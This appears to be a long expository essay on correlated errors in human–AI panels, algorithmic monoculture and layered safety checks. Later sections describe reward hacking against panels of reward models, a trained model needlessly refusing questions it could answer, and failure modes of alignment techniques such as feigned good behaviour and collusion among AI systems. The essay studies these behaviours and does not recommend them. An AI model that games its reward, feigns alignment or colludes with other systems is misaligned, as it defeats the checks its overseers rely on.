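Adding more language models to a panel helps little because the models share so many mistakes. People are an obvious addition because they may make different mistakes. They can be added in two ways. In pooling, the person and the AI answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. In assistance, the person sees the AI's answer before making the final decision.

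If a doctor writes down her diagnosis before she sees a model's, her mistakes depend on the case and her training but not on the model's answer. If she sees the model's answer first, she can adopt its mistake. Pooling separate diagnoses therefore keeps whatever independence the two judges had, while showing her the model's answer first changes it. But a doctor who sees that answer may notice that it makes no sense for this patient, which a fixed rule for combining diagnoses can't do.

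### Pooling physicians with language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested pooling on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform used in the earlier work on pooled diagnoses. They had 40,762 diagnoses from physicians, many given as ranked lists, and asked five 2024-generation models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) for the five most probable diagnoses for each case.

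Zöller and colleagues gave each diagnosis points by its rank, as in the earlier work, and multiplied them by a weight for the judge. They learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Every judge started with a weight of 1. After each training case, the share of the group that was wrong was added to the weight of each judge who was right. In a group of three, a judge who was right alone gained two thirds, two who were right gained a third each, and nobody gained anything when all three were right. All physicians had the same weight, because many had solved only a few cases.

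Mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician improved every model. In a group of physicians, adding the best or second-best model helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that mixed groups also generally beat single judges when all members had equal weight, so the weights were not essential.

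The models missed the correct diagnosis entirely in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases that a model missed. Physicians missed 49 per cent of cases, and the models listed the correct diagnosis in 31 to 51 per cent of those. Both recovery ranges are shares of the missed cases, since 51 per cent of all cases would be more than the physicians missed.

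The same figures give a rough error correlation. If the best model missed 34 per cent of cases and a physician missed 70 per cent of those, both missed 24 per cent of all cases. Physicians missed 49 per cent of cases and the model missed 49 per cent of those, which also gives 24 per cent. Independent judges would both have missed only 17 per cent, so the error correlation was about 0.3. The weakest model's figures give almost the same value. Physicians and models therefore tended to miss the same cases. One physician could correct the best model's errors in at most 10 per cent of all cases, and the weakest model's in at most about 20 per cent.

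When physicians and models were both wrong, however, they tended to be wrong in different ways. Zöller and colleagues found that models shared a first choice with one another more often than with physicians, and that the difference was especially large when both first choices were wrong. A physician and a model were also less likely to name the same disease when both were wrong than they were in general. When errors are spread across different diseases, a correct minority can win more easily.

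Some of the improvement may again come from the format, because a physician could stop after one diagnosis while the models had to list five. The platform's editors also choose cases for their teaching value, which leaves out many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the measured gains as an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

### How much weaker one partner can be

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) shows when a person and a machine make a good pair. Complementarity usually means that a combination is more accurate than each of its parts alone. The paper uses a harder test, in which the mixed pair must be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

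In their model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible answer. The correct answer scores higher on average, but noise can push a wrong one above it. A judge's skill is the size of the correct answer's lead divided by the size of the noise. Let h be the person's skill, m the machine's and ρ the latent correlation between their noise. If the pair combines its scores in the best possible way, its skill D is given by

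D² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

A little algebra turns this into

D² = m² + (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is what the person adds to the machine. It is zero when h equals ρm, so a person with a third of the machine's skill adds nothing when the correlation is one third. When h is less than ρm, the best weight on the person is negative, as it was for the novice who exaggerated the expert's errors.

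Two equally skilled machines with a latent correlation of ρ_M between them have D² = 2m² / (1 + ρ_M). The person is therefore a better partner for the machine than a second machine is when

(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²) > 2m² / (1 + ρ_M).

The test against two people is the same with the roles reversed.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations from an experiment in which 145 people and five neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The latent correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a network, compared with 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With these values, a person needs at least 72 per cent of the machine's skill to help more than a second machine would. A weaker machine needs 79 per cent of the person's skill to help more than a second person would. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs did best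 only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range, roughly where the formula predicts.

The table applies the formula to yes-or-no questions and a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Person's accuracy alone | Pair's accuracy, latent correlation 0.33 | Pair's accuracy, latent correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
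| 95% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

Adding a second machine of the same accuracy, whose errors correlate at 0.71 with those of the first, would bring the pair to 96.2 per cent. For a person to improve on that in place of the second machine, they must be right about 88 per cent of the time if their errors correlate at 0.33 with the first machine's, but only about 75 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. Lower correlation therefore allows a less accurate person to be more useful than a second machine, but the person still needs some minimum accuracy.

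### Why confidence matters in a pair

A panel of two has no majority when its members disagree. If only each judge's verdict and overall accuracy are known, the best policy is to follow the more accurate judge every time, so the pair does no better than that judge alone. The figures in the table assume that both judges also report how sure they are.

Suppose a machine gives a 60 per cent probability that a growth is harmless, while a doctor is 85 per cent sure that it is cancer. Suppose also that cancer was as likely as not beforehand, that the two judgements are independent, and that both are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 85 per cent confidence are right 85 per cent of the time. The probability of cancer is then 79 per cent, so the doctor's answer should prevail even if the machine is more accurate overall. But if the machine were 99 per cent confident in almost every answer,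 including its mistakes, the doctor could hardly ever correct it.

On the most distorted photographs, Steyvers and colleagues found that pairs of a person and a neural network were right 63.6 per cent of the time without any confidence ratings. Adding only the people's ratings raised this to 68.6 per cent, adding only the networks' raised it to 70.7, and adding both raised it to 72.2. People rated their confidence only as low, medium or high, so even a crude rating is worth collecting.

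Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with a simpler one that handles any number of judges. They applied it to 100 neuroscience questions, each pairing a real summary of a study with a copy whose results had been altered. Three Llama 2 language models were somewhat better than human experts at picking the real summary. Adding a person still improved every team of language models, and a language model did better when paired with a person than with another language model.

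When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. Ignoring confidence did no harm on the distorted photographs, where the networks gave high probabilities so often that their confidence carried little information. Teams of networks even did better without it.

### When the person sees the answer first

Someone who always accepts the machine's answer is exactly as accurate as the machine. To do better, she has to overrule it, and on a yes-or-no question that helps only when the machine is wrong. If the machine is right on 90 of 100 cases, there are only ten answers she can improve by overruling them, and 90 she would make wrong. She therefore has to overrule wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she overrules right ones. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the rate has to be more than 99 times as high.

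This may explain much of what Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could average results from tasks with different scales. Combinations did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 worse). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person decided after receiving input from the AI, so the result is mainly about assistance and provides little evidence about pooling judgements.

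The average also covers two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

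Each combination was compared with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever turned out to do better. Choosing the best performer in hindsight can make combinations look worse than they are. But this would lower the results whether the people or the AI did better, so it can't explain why combining them helped in one case and hurt in the other.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and draws on almost entirely different studies.

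| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 106 experiments, mostly older AI | 420 papers, generative AI only |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure in the table is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. For the update, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers themselves and had a model from another family check more papers, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

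The update to the 2024 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to settle the matter. The updated finding is still only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned the experiments to one design or the other.

The medical information service epocrates reports an especially large loss, with GPT-4 alone scoring a median of 92 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it scoring 76. The physicians must have left much sound advice unused. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes made the opposite mistake and gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, although the AI helped greatly with extremely rare diseases, where the physicians had been weakest.

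That study defines the net benefit as the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the AI corrected minus the share of initially right ones that it made wrong. This number can be misleading because the two shares refer to different sets of cases. Suppose a physician is right on 80 of 100 cases. If the AI leads her to correct 30 per cent of her mistakes and abandon 10 per cent of her correct diagnoses, the net benefit is 20 percentage points, even though she has gained six correct diagnoses and lost eight.

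A fair comparison of assistance with pooling needs the same people to judge the same cases with and without advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which argues for combining independent judgments, draws on one such experiment. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed growths in the colon from 504 video clips without advice. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same clips with suggestions from an AI that was right 79 per cent of the time. A researcher can pool the first diagnoses with the AI's and compare the result with the second diagnoses. The order slightly favours assistance, because the doctors had already seen every clip before they received advice.

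### A machine as second reader

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a machine could replace one of them. Suppose that every reader, human or machine, misses 20 per cent of cancers, and that the clinic calls a woman back if either reader sees something suspicious. If the two radiologists' misses have a correlation of 0.4, together they miss 10.4 per cent of cancers. If a machine's misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with a radiologist's, that pair misses 7.2 per cent, even though the machine is no more accurate than the radiologist it replaced.

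The lower correlation also leads to more false alarms when either reader can call a woman back. Suppose each reader flags 5 per cent of healthy women, with the same correlations as before. The two radiologists then call back 7.9 per cent of healthy women between them, and the radiologist and the machine 8.8 per cent, because their false alarms overlap less. If both readers had to agree before a woman was called back, the radiologist and the machine would raise fewer false alarms than the two radiologists but miss more cancers.

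These calculations hold only if the radiologist reads the image before seeing the machine's result. If an all-clear from the machine makes her look less carefully, the two will miss more of the same cases, and the advantage of combining them shrinks. According to epocrates, radiology is the exception where doctors and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. This fits the experiments on assistance, where the combination did best when the person alone outperformed the AI alone.

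### What advice does to a crowd

Advice from a machine can make each person in a group more accurate but make their majority vote less accurate. A machine that advises everyone has the same effect as the opinion leader in the model of majority voting. Suppose nine independent people are each right 80 per cent of the time, and a machine is right 90 per cent of the time. Each person adopts the machine's answer half the time and otherwise judges alone. Each person's accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 93 per cent. When the machine is wrong, each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, so the majority is usually wrong too.

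This need not happen if people already make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time, and their majority votes were right 70.5 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure for majority votes would have been 75.6 per cent. People who had an AI's help while diagnosing were more accurate, shared fewer errors and gained more from voting. The AI probably corrected mistakes that many of them would have made, and the remaining errors were more scattered. Shared errors may also have fallen partly because there were fewer errors overall.

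It is harder to tell whether forecasters have begun to adopt AI's errors. Spiro, who measured correlated errors among three language models, also looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onwards. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts. But those forecasts also pointed towards the true outcome, and a crowd that follows the news would move that way without any influence from AI.

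Spiro therefore estimated how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, controlling for its movement towards the true outcome. The estimate was 2.3 per cent of the distance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.3 per cent, where negative values mean movement away from the models. If a model was 20 percentage points away from the crowd, even the upper end would mean a shift of only about 1.5 points.

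The study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Spiro thinks that about 500 questions would be enough for an 80 per cent chance, but his standard error implies about 1,300. He also obtained the AI forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in February 2023. If forecasters did copy ChatGPT in its first months, they copied an earlier model, and the test could detect this only to the extent that the earlier model's errors resembled those of the later ones.

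In Spiro's comparison of biases by topic, the crowd resembled the models less after ChatGPT's release, although copying should have made it resemble them more. However, a change at least that large would arise by chance 92 per cent of the time, and one of the five topics had only six questions from after the release. Spiro adds that experienced forecasters on Metaculus are probably among the last people to copy a model uncritically. The crowd's forecast there is also a median, so a minority of copiers would hardly move it. Neither test found a clear effect or could have ruled out a modest one.

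### When the model is far more accurate

If an AI is better than any available person, people can raise their accuracy by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should then take part in the decision at all. The difference in accuracy can be large. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for a group of 20 physicians. The physicians saw only some of the cases, but this probably does not explain most of the gap.

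When a person makes the decision with a machine's help, the objection is largely right on present evidence. The better the machine, the more selective the person must be in overruling it, and the experiments show that people on average aren't selective enough. A rule that combines separate answers can at least give a weak judge little weight, but Steyvers and colleagues' condition implies that such a judge has little to add. At a latent correlation of 0.33, a person who is right 70 per cent of the time contributes nothing to a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, however well the rule uses their confidence.

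The studies that found gains from pooling mostly had smaller gaps between people and AI. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models and chose the version of their test on which people came closest to the models. They acknowledge that pooling may no longer help if a model is vastly superior. The models that Zöller and colleagues tested in 2024 missed at least a third of the diagnoses, which left many for physicians to catch, and better models will leave fewer.

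Combining people with AI may bring little benefit, as a comparison on Spanish entrance exams for health professions shows. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, the most popular human answer was wrong on 147 of 828 questions. On those questions, people were right 24 per cent of the time and the models 80 per cent, so a majority vote of the candidates would have been a poor check on the models. On the other questions, the models were right 96 per cent of the time. When the models were wrong, they chose the most popular wrong human answer 64 per cent of the time, about the 65 per cent expected from how plausible the options were. This gives no sign that the models had picked up people's particular misconceptions. Shared misconceptions would have made people even less useful as a check.

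People who are individually too far behind AI to improve its results can still improve them as a group. Zöller and colleagues found that when a model missed a diagnosis, the pooled answers of five physicians included it in 55 to 65 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for one physician. When the five physicians missed it, the models listed it in only 17 to 32 per cent of cases. Five physicians cost much more than one, so a hospital might reserve them for cases where a first physician and the models disagree. Zöller and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, but it would miss mistakes that the physician and the models share.

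People may also have evidence that the machine lacks. In all these comparisons, both sides worked from the same text or images, but a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient. If that made her errors independent of the machine's, a doctor who was right only 80 per cent of the time could cut the error rate of a 99 per cent accurate machine from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If her errors had a latent correlation of 0.33 with the machine's, she would make no noticeable difference. Adding a second machine correlated at 0.71 with the first would cut the error rate to 0.6 per cent, slightly better than adding a doctor whose errors were independent.

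## When many institutions or safety checks depend on similar models

A hospital that pools diagnoses combines them into one answer for each patient. Employers and lenders decide separately, but their mistakes still coincide if they use the same model or models that make similar errors. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Most warnings about it concern a sudden failure that affects everyone at once, but it can also do harm when the model is working normally and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

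### Two firms and one list

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one candidate. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates, or it can buy a ranking from an algorithm that gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

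Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. One of the formulas that Kleinberg and Raghavan use makes a ranking less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking = φ⁻ᵈ / Z.

Here d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is 2 for a recruiter, each wrong pair halves a ranking's probability, and the recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time. A slightly better algorithm, with φ at 2.15, does so 59.5 per cent of the time. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring her.

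| Who uses the algorithm | Firm with the algorithm | Firm with a recruiter | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One firm | 45.8% | 43.4% | 89.2% |
| Both firms | 43.6% | – | 87.1% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises the firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 44.2 to 45.8 per cent if the rival has a recruiter, and from 43.4 to 43.6 per cent if the rival has the algorithm. So both firms buy the algorithm, and both end up worse off than when they had recruiters. The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When the first firm has passed over the outstanding candidate, an independent recruiter at the second firm picks her 73 per cent of the time, but a second firm that takes the next name on the shared list gets her only 68 per cent of the time.

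Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower. They prove that under this formula, however good the recruiters are, some algorithm more accurate than they are will have this effect, though a much better one won't. When φ is 3, two firms that share the algorithm hire the outstanding candidate 92.3 per cent of the time.

The losses in their numerical examples are mostly small. With three candidates and a different model of error, two firms that shared an algorithm did about 4 per cent worse than two that used recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, sharing lowered the average value of a hire only from 0.552 to 0.551. In extreme cases, where a bad hire costs more than he produces, sharing can turn the firms' combined gain into a loss. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Sharing does no harm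 under one standard formula for these errors, and in a simulation with 15 candidates the second firm did better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

### Rejected everywhere

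Even when the average quality of hires falls only slightly, one applicant can lose a great deal if every employer turns them down, an outcome called systemic exclusion. Kim and colleagues, who measured how often language models choose the same wrong answers, also simulated a job market with 20 models and 60 real résumés. Each firm used a model to rank the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter.

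If each firm interviewed a quarter of applicants, chosen at random and independently of the other firms, the share of applicants with no interview would be 0.75ⁿ for n firms, or 0.3 per cent for 20 firms. If all the firms used one model, it would be 75 per cent. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, roughly the share expected from five or six firms choosing applicants at random. The share was somewhat higher when the firms used only the newest model from each company, or only models from one company, but still far below 75 per cent.

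The 0.3 per cent figure is a poor target because it is the rate expected if firms ignore the applicants' merits. Twenty perfectly accurate firms would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude everyone else. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be right when a résumé is a poor fit. The 20 per cent therefore measures how similarly the models rank people. Finding out how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview would require an independent assessment of their résumés.

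### When the number of jobs is fixed

Two of Kim's co-authors, Peng and Garg, had earlier questioned whether monoculture shuts more people out at all. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), they point out that firms keep making offers until they fill their vacancies. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 of them will go without whether or not the firms share a model, though sharing one changes which 500.

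In their model, every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only a noisy score. Each firm makes an offer to anyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When all firms share one score, an applicant who clears the cutoff clears it everywhere and can take the job she most wants. With independent scores, she may clear it at only one firm, which is often not her favourite. So on average, monoculture gets applicants jobs they like better.

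The firms hire less well with a shared score than with independent ones. With independent scores, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, strong applicants almost always get one and weak applicants almost never do, provided that very large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. Together the firms then hire nearly the best people available, even though each firm judges badly by itself. With a shared score, one unlucky error keeps a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker applicant takes her place. Some strong applicants therefore have a better chance of getting their favourite job with a shared score, but a lower risk of having no job with independent scores.

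Independent scoring also favors people who can apply widely, since each application is another chance. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated market of 60 applicants and 30 single-job firms. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. Applicants also got jobs they had ranked higher when firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg had predicted.

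The prediction about firms was only partly correct. Among the markets that used language models, the one with a single randomly chosen model produced the worst hires, judged by human ratings of the résumés. But the best hires came from the newest models, because their greater accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of having more correlated errors than a random selection of models.

I find the argument about fixed vacancies convincing for jobs and university places, but it doesn't carry over easily to loans, because banks don't have to make a fixed number of them. If every bank's model rejects the same shopkeeper, the banks may lend less. Peng and Garg also say that their results don't address racial or social bias, which a shared model could spread to every employer.

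### What financial regulators have warned of

In financial markets, similar models can do harm even when each is right. One fund selling a share that looks overpriced has little effect, but if a hundred funds sell it in the same minute, they push the price down further and may force others to sell.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that the "potential future use" of more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Finextra's *BofE eyes AI's risk to financial stability* reports that the Bank's concerns included wide use of a small number of open-source or purchased models, or of the same underlying data.

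The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks and regulators, published advice on monitoring AI that October. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, the advice includes watching for common data or pre-trained models that could make firms act as a herd. But the FSB says market correlations are particularly difficult to monitor, because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency. If regulators can hardly detect these correlations, a calm market is weak evidence that the danger is small.

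The Board has paid more attention to shared suppliers. According to the FSB's (2025) summary, the case study in its 2025 report looks at financial institutions' reliance on a few critical AI service providers. In August 2026 the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about advanced AI models, and the FSB's (2026) account of his letter stresses cyber risk and the resilience of outside providers.

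Dependence on suppliers has already caused losses. A global IT outage in July 2024 cost about $5.4 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, which describes a Canadian regulators' report that used the outage as a case study. The outage shows what happens when many firms lose the same service at once, but it isn't evidence that firms with similar models trade alike. Unlike an outage, which customers notice immediately, a shared misjudgement of risk could go unnoticed until prices fall.

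### Ten layers and one shared cause

Similarity between models also matters when one organisation relies on several safety checks. Engineers often stack checks so that one catches what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. An accident then happens only if every check fails, so the risk depends on how often they all fail together, known as the co-failure rate.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they fail in exactly the same conditions. In the second case, a single check that fails once in a hundred would be safer than all ten layers.

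Even a rare shared cause removes most of the benefit. Suppose that some event, like a power cut that disables every alarm in a building, has a probability c of defeating all the layers at once. Otherwise each of n layers fails independently with probability f. Then

chance that every layer fails = c + (1 − c)fⁿ.

Adding layers shrinks only the last term, so the total can't fall below c. In the table, each layer fails 10 per cent of the time and a shared cause has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

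| Layers | Independent failures only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 9.9 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from four layers to ten hardly reduces the risk. If the designer keeps four layers and makes the shared cause ten times rarer, the risk falls to 1 in 5,000, one fifth of the risk with ten layers and the original cause.

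Testing can easily miss such a cause. If engineers run 3,000 trials and the layers never fail together, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the joint failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They would need about 30 billion trials without a joint failure to support the figure of one in ten billion with the same confidence. Even then, the trials would cover only causes that can occur during testing.

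### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm. They take seven techniques and ask which of seven general failure modes could defeat each:

- Developers may be unwilling to pay what the technique costs.
- AI capabilities may grow very large or jump suddenly.
- A model may learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
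- Several AI systems may collude.
- Training on a narrow bad habit may produce bad behaviour in general.
- Checking an answer may be hardly easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
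| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter activity inside the model that they have linked to traits like honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
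| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The top three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five failure modes, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because the only failure mode that clearly applies to both is poor generalization to new situations. That failure mode affects every technique in the table except Scientist AI, whose main weakness is its cost.

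Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with common weaknesses. For example, suppose the existing check fails 10 per cent of the time. If a second check also fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but misses 60 per cent of what the first one misses, both fail together 6 per cent of the time. If the second check instead fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, both fail together 3 per cent of the time.

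Dung and Mai based every entry in their table on argument, and they call the analysis highly exploratory. They didn't measure how often any technique fails, so the counts give a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. For example, iterated amplification is marked in the table as not prone to feigned good behaviour or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Two checks with a shared weakness also don't always fail on the same cases, as Knight and Leveson found with programs that shared a faulty rule.

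### When a model trains against the panel

Researchers have measured shared failures in panels of reward models, which are one kind of safeguard. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model can also earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Averaging several reward models should make this harder, since an answer would have to get too high a score from most of them.

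Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested panels of five reward models. Some panels had members with separate initial training, while others had members that shared it and differed only in the final stage. Each panel picked the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for panels with shared initial training and 90 per cent for those with separate initial training. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data decided which summaries won, so it may have shared some of the panels' errors. A language model without that training also preferred the panels' choices, but its ratings showed more reward hacking.

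Some tricks earned higher scores from every member of a panel. After training against a panel, a chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.

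An ordinary panel meets its shared blind spots only as often as they come up. Training searches for them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple form of this search, in which a model writes K answers and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve and have no constant bias, the average amount by which the panel overrates its choice is at most

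√(2v × ln K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error and ln is the natural logarithm. Take five judges whose errors each have a typical size of 1 point. With 64 answers to choose from, the limit is 1.3 points if their errors are independent and 2.2 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would only lower it to 2.0. With 4,096 answers, the limit for the five correlated judges rises to 3.2.

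Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Finding one requires either further assumptions or an outside check on quality.

Later work also found that panels help up to a point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: the closer the panel's score is to the true reward, the more of the improvement in score is real. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics against several evaluators improved at first and then got worse, while the evaluators' reward kept rising. The same collapse had occurred with a single evaluator.

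*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a clear case of a shared blind spot. Yue and Vance trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with AI judges deciding which answers earned a reward. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the Llama model said "I don't know" to 98 per cent of new questions about capitals of former states that it had answered correctly before, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. It had not lost the knowledge, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions it had refused.

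Adding judges didn't solve the problem. When one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. (On a different task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers.) A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two trained models then refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they had known. Strictness explains part of this, since the models still lost 19 and 50 per cent of those capitals when the rejections were random and they abstained equally often. The loss of this one kind of question wasn't visible in the models' overall accuracy or abstention rate.

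Some developers discard training examples on which the judges disagree, because the reward for those examples seems unreliable. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses such a filter, warns that the filter could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem the others miss.

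## Choosing, weighting and reading a panel

Whoever runs a panel whose judges make overlapping errors can still decide who sits on it, how much each vote counts, how many votes a decision needs and which verdicts to check. These choices are easy to compare with language models, because researchers can store the votes once and recount them under different rules.

### What a new judge adds

A less accurate candidate can be more useful to a panel than the most accurate one. In a majority vote of three on yes-or-no questions, the third judge affects the result only when the first two disagree. Suppose judges A and B are each right on 80 of 100 questions. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and they disagree on 20. The third judge decides only those 20, so a candidate's accuracy on the other 80 doesn't matter.

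| Third judge | Right on all 100 | Right on the 20 that split A and B | Majority right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 79 | 8 | 78 |
| D | 72 | 15 | 85 |

C is almost as accurate as A and B, but adding C leaves the panel less accurate than A alone. D makes many more mistakes, mostly on questions where A and B are both right and outvote D.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers tell the most about the truth to someone who already has the panel's answers. If a model's errors are equally likely whichever answer is correct, its contribution is

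information its answers carry about the truth − overlap between its answers and the panel's + overlap between its errors and the panel's.

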